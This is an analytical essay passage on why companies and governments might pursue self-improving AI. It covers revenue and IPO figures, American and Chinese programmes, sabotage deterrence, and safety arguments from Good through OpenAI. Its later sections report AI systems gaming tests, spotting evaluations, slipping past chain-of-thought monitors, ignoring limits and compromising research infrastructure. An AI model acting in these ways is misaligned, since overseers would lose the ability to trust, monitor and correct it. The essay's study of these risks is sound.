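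This reply assumes that AI that is good at research will produce AI that is good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues describe how that could fail. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. AI might keep getting better at making training code efficient, where a computer can check the answer, while making little progress at work that is hard to score or has little data to learn from. The company would then train its models very efficiently, but its customers would like the product no more than last year's. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though a narrow system might also happen to find a better way to learn that works for other tasks.

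Selling AI for ordinary work also pays for some of the research. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys chips to train even better models. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is obviously already running within individual companies, although outside investors still provide most of the money that AI developers spend. So even if Erdil and Barnett are right about where most of the value lies, an AI company could still sensibly start with its own research.

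### Would customers rather have tools?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone needs a single autonomous agent. Customers want particular tasks done, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and separate AI services could do each one within set limits. Drexler thought this applied to AI research too. One service could propose new designs, another could test them, and people could decide which to use. AI would still improve AI, but no agent would rewrite itself in pursuit of its own goals.

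The writer Gwern Branwen answered an earlier version of this idea in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Gwern argued that a tool that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and more expensive than an agent that acts on its own, so competition favours the agent. Agents would also be more intelligent, Gwern argued, because they can choose which experiments to run, which data to learn from and how long to think about a problem. On this view, a customer who asks for a tool may still buy an agent because it gets more done.

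Anthropic's trouble with code review fits Gwern's argument. If agents write 100 changes a day and people can check only 20, the company has to leave 80 waiting, hire more reviewers or let AI do some of the checking. Anthropic now runs an automated reviewer on every proposed change. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

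OpenAI's figures are more mixed. Its researchers delegate long tasks to agents and often run several at once, which is not how people normally use a tool. But they had to intervene in more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded, and an agent left alone might have failed at many of those. Drexler's arrangement is also close to OpenAI's stated goal of an automated researcher that works under human supervision and could help with safety research too. A company can get most of the benefit of compute multipliers with this arrangement, for as long as people can keep up with the supervision.

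### What investors paid for

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. Operating costs rose faster than revenue, turning a $974 million profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss. Anthropic blamed $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than under its long-term contracts, and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

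The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion is misleading because most of it is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the company profitable and puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion.

Even a modest multiplier could be valuable. If a multiplier of 1.13x had cut Anthropic's need for that short-term computing power by 11%, the company would have saved about $567 million and broken even. This assumes that the multiplier would apply to whatever the company was using the computers for. A better way to train models does not necessarily make it cheaper to answer customers' questions.

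The company might not keep the savings for long, either. According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. He suggests that competitors' lower prices may be one reason. When rivals find similar improvements, much of the benefit passes to customers, just as the first owner of Hanson's copyable lawyer lost most of the profit once others could make copies too. The company therefore needs a steady supply of new multipliers, which gives it a reason to want AI that can find them. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

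Anthropic has also made about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which Rijo describes as stretching over the next two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments outside that total. Spread evenly over 20 years, the $895 billion would be about $45 billion a year. Four quarters like the third would bring in about $68 billion, so the commitments look affordable if revenue holds up, but they leave much less money for the company's other expenses.

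Investors were not put off, and Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Buyers at that price must expect a lot of growth, but they don't necessarily expect Claude to build its own successor. Selling far more of the same kind of work to far more customers could also justify the price.

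## What do armed forces and governments want from these projects?

Governments paid for brain research and AI long before either offered investors a return. They can fund work for decades without a product to sell, and they care a lot about what rival countries can do.

A general may want better weapons, and an intelligence agency may want software that can search more satellite photographs than its analysts can. A finance minister may want economic growth, and a president may want the prestige of leading the first country to build the technology. A government may also want to keep a rival from taking the lead, even if it has little use for the technology.

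Growth and denial are easy to confuse because officials call both "competitiveness". If an American laboratory and a Chinese one discovered the same cheap way to design drugs, both countries would become richer. That should please a government that wanted growth, but it wouldn't help one that wanted to stay ahead.

### Three American programmes

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, have run three large programmes on machine intelligence or brain-like computing.

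| Programme | Agency and start | Approximate budget | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | DARPA, 1983 | $1 billion over ten years | Machine intelligence for vehicles, pilots and commanders |
| SyNAPSE | DARPA, 2008 | $100 million | Brain-like chips that use little power |
| MICrONS | IARPA, 2016 | $100 million | Better machine-learning algorithms, taken from the cortex |

Strategic Computing began soon after Japan announced its "Fifth Generation" project to build computers that could reason. DARPA planned to develop faster chips, use them to run programs that could see, understand speech and plan, and build those programs into military systems. The Army would get a vehicle that drove itself, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle.

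The vehicle learned to follow a road in tests but handled shadows and changing light poorly, and DARPA ended that work in the late 1980s. The programme advanced parallel computing and speech recognition but did not produce the general machine intelligence its planners had hoped for. Japan's project also ended without reaching its main goals. DARPA had used the fear of losing to Japan to get money from Congress, although Japan was an ally and turned out not to be close to winning.

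SyNAPSE's best-known product was TrueNorth, a chip that IBM presented in 2014. It had a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses and ran on about 70 milliwatts, a power draw that would suit a battery-powered drone that has to recognise objects. IBM's long-term goal was a machine with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that used one kilowatt. Ten thousand TrueNorth chips would have had enough neurons and used about 700 watts, but with less than 3% of the synapses.

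Programmers loaded whatever network they wanted onto TrueNorth, and its wiring did not come from any animal. In 2012 the IBM team also simulated a network with roughly as many synapses as a human brain, running about 1,500 times slower than real time. The team said it was not a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain.

MICrONS drew more directly on biology. In 2016 a machine-learning system typically needed thousands of labelled pictures to learn to recognise a new kind of object, whereas an animal may need only a few. Intelligence agencies could use software that recognises a new type of missile launcher from one photograph, so IARPA paid teams to study how the cortex learns from so few examples. The teams recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched video clips, then sliced and imaged the same tissue and traced its wiring.

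The main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. The map covers a cubic millimetre, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Researchers used it to show, for example, that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other. The map is a major scientific resource, and the project may have done more for neuroscience than IARPA expected, but it did less for machine learning. By the time the map was published, AI companies had taught their models to recognise new objects from a few examples by training them on far more data, without using the map.

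### Has any military tried to emulate a person?

No public military programme has aimed to emulate a whole brain. MICrONS came closest in method, because it combined a wiring map with recordings from the same animal, as Zanichelli and colleagues recommend for emulation. But it covered only about a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain, and IARPA wanted to learn the brain's algorithms rather than emulate the mouse. DARPA has also funded implants that help soldiers with brain injuries form memories, but these stimulate a living brain rather than copy it.

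Nobody outside government can rule out a secret project. But an advanced one would be hard to hide, since fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation and mapping a human brain would cost trillions of dollars at recent prices.

A military might still want an emulation if someone else developed the technology. It could copy its best codebreaker, much as Hanson's employer copies a lawyer. It would also have to guard the file very closely, because an enemy who stole it could interrogate thousands of copies at once and restart any that refused to talk.

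### China's official aims and what outsiders see in them

China's 2016 five-year plan included brain science and brain-inspired research among its major science projects through 2030. That year, the neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming and colleagues described the design as one body with two wings. The body is basic research on how the brain produces thought, and the wings are brain-inspired computing and the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease. The government formally launched the project in 2021, with a reported budget of about 5 billion yuan ($750 million) for the first five years. Chinese researchers have since published detailed atlases of the cell types in macaque brains.

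The State Council's 2017 AI plan is more openly competitive. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It listed brain-inspired computing among several areas of basic theory, and called for civilian and military researchers to share their results. These aims cover economic strength, international standing and defence. Neither this plan nor Poo's account proposes to emulate a particular person.

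Outside analysts have seen a more unified effort. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in 2020 that China was trying to "merge" AI and neuroscience. They treated brain-inspired AI, connectomics and brain-computer interfaces as parts of a national programme and advised the US government to monitor it. They worked from Chinese sources, and the official documents do list these fields together. But a laboratory that maps monkey brains and a company that sells implants can apply for the same fund without following a common plan. Chinese officers have also written about military uses of brain science, which shows interest but not how much money followed.

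Brain-inspired hardware is easy to mistake for emulation. In 2025 Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey, a computer with more than 2 billion artificial neurons, about a third as many as a macaque has. As with TrueNorth, the number of neurons doesn't indicate whether anyone copied their connections from an animal.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used its first recommendation to ask Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain.

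The wording suggests that the aim was to reach AGI first. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces and so had a commercial incentive to favour military spending on AI. The commission's recommendations did not mention AI safety, though they asked for an investigation into the safety testing of imported consumer products. Critics pointed out that the commission offered little evidence that China was itself racing towards AGI. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China.

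Such a project might not need public money. The original Manhattan Project consumed 0.4% of US GDP, or roughly $120 billion at today's GDP, and private companies already spend more than that on AI. A government could provide secrecy, military security and legal priority for chips and electricity. It could also take control of the result, which the companies might oppose.

A year later President Trump made the same comparison when he launched the Genesis Mission, but his aim was to apply AI to science. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), his order as published in the Federal Register, describes a race for "global technology dominance" and calls for an effort comparable in urgency to the Manhattan Project. Trump directs the Department of Energy to combine federal datasets and supercomputers in one platform, train scientific models on the data, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and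 automate experiments. The listed benefits include national security, "energy dominance", higher productivity and American leadership, so Trump appealed to all four state motives. The whole mission depends on funding from Congress.

The Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has denied reports that the department was taking money from other research to fund it.

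The awards fit the scientific purpose. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 projects that will share $159 million, and puts the first year's total at 297 projects. One team will build a digital model of a fusion device, another will look for better ways to extract rare-earth elements, and a third will use AI to design chips that work in space. None of these three is trying to build an AI that designs its own successor, though the chip design methods could become a small part of a self-improvement loop if they also worked for AI chips.

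The companies that are trying to do so have joined as suppliers. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others committed $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium. That is about 15 times the value of the 12 awards, although the credits presumably cost the companies less than their stated value. The companies may also gain customers among government scientists.

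The words "Super Intelligence" in the department's announcement are not evidence of a more ambitious programme. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", though Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some still use the old term. Trump said in December that the technology is "not artificial, it's super", but added that it might sometimes be too super and needs a little care. The change costs almost nothing and makes ordinary AI sound grander, so prestige explains it better than any new plan to build superintelligence.

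### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The clearest American policy of denying technology to a rival concerns chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced chips, whereas its previous policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead. The next month the government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions cost American chipmakers revenue, so they are better evidence than a speech that the government wanted to stay ahead, though officials also wanted to slow China's military in particular.

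Trump has kept the goal of staying ahead of China. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports that he backed self-regulation by the industry and promised to preserve America's lead. China's recent policy puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy, a goal that a government can pursue without reaching superintelligence first. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

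Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave American regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay "under human control". They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

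In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement is also much narrower than a limit on self-improvement, because a country could keep an officer in charge of every missile and still let AI design its next AI without supervision.

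### Could a small lead be decisive?

The argument for racing depends on whether a small lead in AI would grow into a large one. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote the fullest account of this argument with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. All three oppose racing, even though the argument seems to support it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a country with an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. The country could run 10,000 copies, which would do as much work as a million human researchers. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall speedup to tenfold, the country would make a decade of AI progress in a year.

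A simple calculation shows why this might matter to a general. Let $L$ be a country's lead in years and $s$ the speedup. By the time its rival starts the same process, the leader is ahead by

$$\text{gap} = s \times L$$

years of progress at the old rate. With a tenfold speedup, a lead of six months becomes five years' worth of progress. If the rival then moves just as fast, it will always be six months behind, but each six months now contains as much change as five years used to.

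Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of military advantage that AI could give a country. In the first, the country could defeat its rivals in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. It might have a cyberweapon that could disable a power grid, or much better drones. In the second, which they call a strategic monopoly, the country could also neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. AI might find every submarine and mobile launcher, or make missile defence work. The rest of the world would then have to accept whatever terms that country set.

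Being first to superintelligence might not give a country control of the world. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and it did not gain that kind of control. It had few bombs at first, and Soviet spies helped to shorten its lead. Superintelligence might be different because it could speed up every other military invention too, but people would still have to build those inventions. Even if an AI designed a submarine detector in an afternoon, a navy would need years to manufacture the sensors and place them across an ocean. The argument for a decisive advantage is strongest for cyberweapons because they don't have to be manufactured.

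### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a lead could be decisive, and argue that for this reason nobody should expect to get one. If China believed that an American project would soon give Washington power over it, it would be irrational for China to wait. It would also have a reason to act if it expected the Americans to lose control of their AI, since that could endanger everyone. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate.

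A rival could escalate in five steps.

1. Spy on the project to find out what it is building.
2. Sabotage it secretly, for example by corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack its computers, cooling or power supply with cyberweapons.
4. Bomb the data centres or power stations.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They consider the commission's proposal dangerous because they think the project would struggle to defend itself. A desert compound full of chips would be visible from space. Putting a huge data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a hacker or a disloyal employee could still breach its security. Many of the best researchers the project needed would also be Chinese nationals.

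The threat has to be very reliable, however, because the prize is so large. Suppose that a project costs $200 billion and a government values a monopoly at $2 trillion. Both numbers are invented. If sabotage would stop the project with probability $q$, going ahead still looks worthwhile when

$$(1-q) \times \$2 \text{ trillion} > \$200 \text{ billion}$$

which is true unless $q$ is at least 90%. A threat of wider war would deter the government at a lower probability, but the rival might then be afraid to carry it out.

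Detection is another difficulty. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but satellite images of a data centre don't show whether its computers are answering customers' questions or designing the next model. Better algorithms would make detection harder still, since a project that needed a tenth of the chips could be hidden in a smaller building. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules, though they admit this is speculative. Without something like it, a government might sabotage a harmless data centre or miss a dangerous one.

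The arguments for racing and for sabotage both depend on the lead being decisive. If governments expected a rival to catch up within a year or two, they would have much less reason to start a secret project or to attack one.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about how much risk a frightened government would accept. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk of losing control above 10%, more than 33,000 times Compton's limit. Giella reports that Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, recently wrote that it is hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained" self-improvement.

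### National standing in Tokyo

A country that can't outspend the United States or China may still want to show that it belongs among the leaders in AI. In 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement and justified it largely on those grounds. In its announcement, the company described AI as a chance for Japan to "reclaim its position at the frontier of global innovation". The company also compared self-improving AI to the Japanese factories that became world leaders through continual small improvements, despite the country's lack of natural resources.

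Sakana argues that Japan's smaller supply of chips will force its researchers to find efficient methods. It cites its ShinkaEvolve system, which uses language models to improve programs and solved a difficult optimisation problem with only 150 trial solutions. Another of its systems beat all 804 human participants in a programming contest. Sakana wants self-improvement that works on "national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets", so that more countries can build AI for their own needs. The argument is about sovereignty as well as prestige, because a government that rents its AI from a foreign company could lose access in a dispute.

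Efficient methods would help Japan, but they might not help it catch up. Sakana plans to publish its work openly, so if a new method doubled what every chip could do, an American company with 100 times as many chips could adopt it and still have 100 times the effective compute. Japan would gain a more useful AI industry and some international credit without moving up the ranking. That could be good enough for a government that mainly wants growth or independence.

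Sakana is a private company, so its announcement can't show what Japan's government wants. The company says the national strategy for AI infrastructure gives it institutional support, so it has an incentive to describe its research as a national cause. It also admits that its self-improving systems have found shortcuts around their constraints and made changes that passed tests but failed in real use. A government that paid for such systems to gain independence from foreign companies would still have to control the systems.

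### Britain's case for human control

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, described AI that builds itself without human control as a "dangerous tipping point". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants governments to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would have four parts:

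- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

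Burnham did not propose to ban AI that improves AI. Under the looser definitions, a company could keep using AI to write code and run experiments as long as people could understand the results and intervene. It would be hard to tell when supervision had become a formality. An engineer who approves 100 changes a day without having time to read them is still formally in charge. The compact would need a test for that case, and the institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting.

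Human control of AI also serves the ordinary interests of a state. An army has no use for a weapon it can't control, and a government can't tax or regulate an economy it no longer understands. Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, which would protect voters' power over companies as well as human power over machines. When Xi asks for human control, he presumably includes control by the Chinese Communist Party. Leaders with very different political systems can therefore all call for human control while disagreeing about who should have it.

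Britain has other motives too. The government suspected that AI tools had enabled a recent cyberattack on its welfare ministry, and its latest budget put £500 million towards testing advanced AI and protecting public services from attack. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, describes Burnham's pitch for Britain as an honest broker between larger powers, a role that would bring it prestige. The warning may still be right, but Britain would give up less than the United States by acting on it, because the leading American companies have much more to lose from a slower race.

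## Can safety be a reason to build?

Burnham wants people to keep control of AI because he thinks AI that builds itself could be dangerous. Some of the people trying to build such AI agree, and they give the danger as a reason to build it. They think a more capable machine could protect people from threats they can't handle alone, including other machines.

### Good's condition

This argument is as old as the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He did not defend the claim in the abstract but went straight on to the design of the machine, which he thought would probably contain vast artificial neural circuits.

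The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, infers a motive from Good's life and from interviews with his friends. Good was a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, when early computers helped to defeat Germany. By the 1960s the threats included nuclear war, and Barrat thinks Good hoped a machine would come to the rescue again. This is a guess, but it fits what Good wrote in 1962. He expected intelligent machines to give useful political and economic advice, which he said would be needed because the machines would also cause unemployment and overpopulation.

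Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat says that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* is an exception. Earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion could lead to utopia or to human extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

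The 1965 condition is close to circular. If people can trust a machine to give honest advice about how to control it, they already have a good deal of control over it. The way to avoid the circularity is to work in stages, using a modest machine that is docile enough to help control a slightly stronger one, and so on. OpenAI's plan for automated safety research depends on something like this.

Good himself later wrote, in a 1998 biographical note for an award, that "survival" in his opening sentence should probably be "extinction". He still expected the machine to be built, but thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over.

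### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, began by trying to build it as fast as possible. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed a "seed AI" that would start less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself. He wanted it built by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he expected nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) to lead to wars that could kill everyone. The plan called for an open-source project, a new AI industry, and a readiness to fight or evade regulation.

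That March, Yudkowsky had put humanity's chance of survival at 30% at most. He thought a nanotechnology war would come before 2015, while the most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020. Given those odds, he wrote, he could not be picky about what kind of superintelligence he got. Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, replied on the same mailing list that minds far beyond human understanding were a greater threat than wars fought by people, and that his own solution was to move to Mars.

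The nanotechnology war did not come, and Yudkowsky later concluded that his own AI would have wiped out humanity. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls realising that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be moral, but he came to see intelligence as a process that steers the future towards whatever goal it has. Greater intelligence would therefore make a machine with a bad goal better at reaching it.

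The change took several years. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) already discussed how to design a benevolent AI, though he remembers treating this as a precaution at the time. The institute he co-founded in 2000 to speed up AI, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned to alignment around 2003, according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Since 2023, its main aim has been an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

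The race continued after the move away from speed, but the rival was now careless AI developers rather than nanotechnology. A 2004 mailing-list post, *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that somebody has to build a friendly AI before somebody else builds an unsafe self-improving one, which would be easier. Commenting on Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, said he thought that people who worked on safety without a concrete AI design would miss important things and finish after someone else had built a powerful AI. He thought it was better to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, even if it was still likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky answered that safety can't be added to a design as a separate part, because a system's goals run through all of it. Another commenter pointed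 out that arriving first is useless if the plan doesn't work.

Nick Bostrom made a more careful case for haste in 2002. He argued that superintelligence has its own dangers, but people will have to face them at some point anyway, and having it early would reduce other risks. For example, it could shorten the period between the first dangerous nanomachines and the defences against them. The satirical post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes this passage and takes the reasoning to an extreme. Suppose that survival would allow 10⁵² future lives, and a project has one chance in 10⁴⁰ of securing it. At $3,000 per life saved, the project is worth

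$$10^{52} \times 10^{-40} \times \$3{,}000 = \$3 \text{ quadrillion}$$

The writer then asks for $1 million a year. The same calculation would rule out the project if it had one chance in 10⁴⁰ of causing extinction. With stakes this large, the case for the project depends on whether it makes survival more or less likely overall, and Yudkowsky had got that wrong in 1999.

### OpenAI's two reasons

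OpenAI made the current version of the argument in two texts published on the same day in September 2026. It wrote that automated research could help build defences against increasingly capable AI and help solve alignment, since an automated AI researcher could also work as a safety researcher.

Pachocki explains why OpenAI might need the help. Developers now align models in two main ways. They can reward a model for behaviour that fits a written set of principles, which works well on average but can fail in situations the training did not cover. They can also build on the decent behaviour a model picked up from its training text, but later training on very hard tasks can teach it to reason its way around those values. With both methods, it is hard to predict how the model will behave in new situations. Pachocki says nobody has a satisfactory theory of this, and doubts that anyone will develop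 one soon without more powerful AI.

Pachocki calls defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. AI agents are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and someone could train one to do harm. Such an agent might go further than its operator intended, and trick or blackmail people into helping it. AI could also help someone engineer a pathogen. Pachocki wants powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new kinds of protection.

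Neither OpenAI nor Pachocki argues that this justifies rushing. OpenAI says these are reasons to develop useful automated research, but not to make rapid RSI a goal. It admits it does not know how to reach full RSI safely, and says the decision should depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choice. Pachocki calls racing ahead at all costs "absurd", and thinks no company has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

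OpenAI has also suggested, in *Hello World*, the opening post on its alignment blog, that safety experiments could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as recursive self-improvement gets closer. Researchers can do much of that work on existing models.

### Would alignment keep up?

Suppose that, at today's pace, researchers need ten more years to learn how to align a superintelligence and five to build one. Both numbers are invented. If automation makes all research ten times faster, alignment takes one year and superintelligence takes six months, so the dangerous machine still comes first. Let $W_A$ and $W_C$ be the years of alignment and capability work remaining, and $s_A$ and $s_C$ the speedups that automation gives to each. Alignment comes first only if

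$$\frac{s_A}{s_C} > \frac{W_A}{W_C}$$

In this example, automation has to speed up alignment more than twice as much as capability.

Fortune reports both the hope that recursive self-improvement will produce a safety breakthrough and many safety experts' fears about where it will lead. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation will favour capability over safety. An automated researcher can try thousands of changes and keep those that raise a score, and capability research has many such scores. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, the best result rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% in early 2026. A model can't easily fake a working repair. No comparable test shows whether a model would stay honest if it could get away with lying.

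Models can also recognise safety tests. Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model suspected a test in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. Suppressing the internal signal made misbehaviour modestly more common. An automated researcher that kept whatever improved the safety score might therefore select models that are good at spotting tests.

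The best evidence against Lermen is Anthropic's experiment in which Claude agents far outdid two human researchers on a safety problem. It shows that alignment work can go much faster when there is a score to improve. But people had to supply that score, and Lermen points out that other parts of alignment are still partly conceptual. For example, no test can determine what an AI should do when two people it answers to give it conflicting instructions, so adding more agents would produce more proposals without showing which one is right.

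A company could partly offset this by assigning more agents to safety. If an agent were a quarter as productive at alignment as at capability research, assigning four times as many agents to alignment could make up the difference, as long as the work could be divided among them.

Pachocki would also question whether the two kinds of research are separate. He says alignment advances have usually come out of general progress. One was training on human feedback, which made early AI assistants usable. Another was monitoring a model's reasoning, which became possible only once models reasoned in words. On this view, stronger models reduce the alignment work that remains. But they can also add to it, and Pachocki reports that monitoring is already becoming less reliable.

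### Could people check the results?

Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would produce about 10,000 times as much text as a thousand people could read, even if those people read 40 hours a week. A fast model produces about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so the automated researchers would produce about a trillion a day, while the people would read roughly 100 million words a day. If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI computing power has been growing, the ratio will reach about a million within four years.

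This somewhat overstates the problem, because nobody needs to read everything. The head of a laboratory reads the researchers' results, not their every thought. But the head can usually assume that the researchers aren't trying to deceive anyone, and here people would be checking whether that is true.

So other AI systems would have to read most of the output and pass summaries or warnings to people. OpenAI's main method is to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish this text during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki gives three reasons why this is getting less dependable:

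- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

He thinks that researchers may find solutions, perhaps by combining the written reasoning with measurements from inside the network. Lermen adds that an automated researcher seeking efficiency might adopt designs that reason in numbers instead of words, which would be much harder to monitor. Human reviewers would probably also relax after a few rounds of good results, as people supervising other automated systems tend to.

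Lermen's deeper objection is that a trustworthy AI overseer is one of the things alignment research is supposed to produce, which is Good's circle again. Working in stages might avoid the circle if people can verify the first overseer themselves and each overseer can reliably check a slightly more capable one. But an early mistake could pass from one overseer to the next, and faster research would leave less time to find it.

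### Does the defender need the strongest model?

Defenders have some advantages in cybersecurity. A software company has its own source code, and if it gets the best model first, it can find and repair a flaw before attackers know about it. Pachocki thinks there is now a narrow window to do this for critical systems. But this is a stronger case for using today's best models quickly, and giving defenders access before everyone else, than for training the next ones quickly.

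Suppose attackers get an equally good model six months after defenders do, and a hospital takes nine months to install the repairs. The hospital is exposed for three months. If AI progress doubles in speed, the attackers might catch up in three months. If the hospital still takes nine, it would be exposed for six. These numbers are also invented, and AI might speed up the repairs too. But hospitals have to test new software before they rely on it, and a vaccine against an engineered pathogen would still need trials and factories. Where these slower steps limit the defence, defenders need a longer lead more than a smarter model.

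Defence does require a strong model when only AI can react quickly enough, for example against thousands of hostile agents breaking into systems at once. But the defending model also has to be safe. OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Pachocki says the agents in the related incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits. A defending model that behaved this way could cause the kind of attack it was meant to stop.

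The defence argument also assumes that others will keep building dangerous AI. If governments could verifiably slow everyone down, defenders would have more time and face weaker attackers. Pachocki asks for that kind of coordination, so his argument for building quickly applies mainly if coordination fails.

### Would a human mind be safer?

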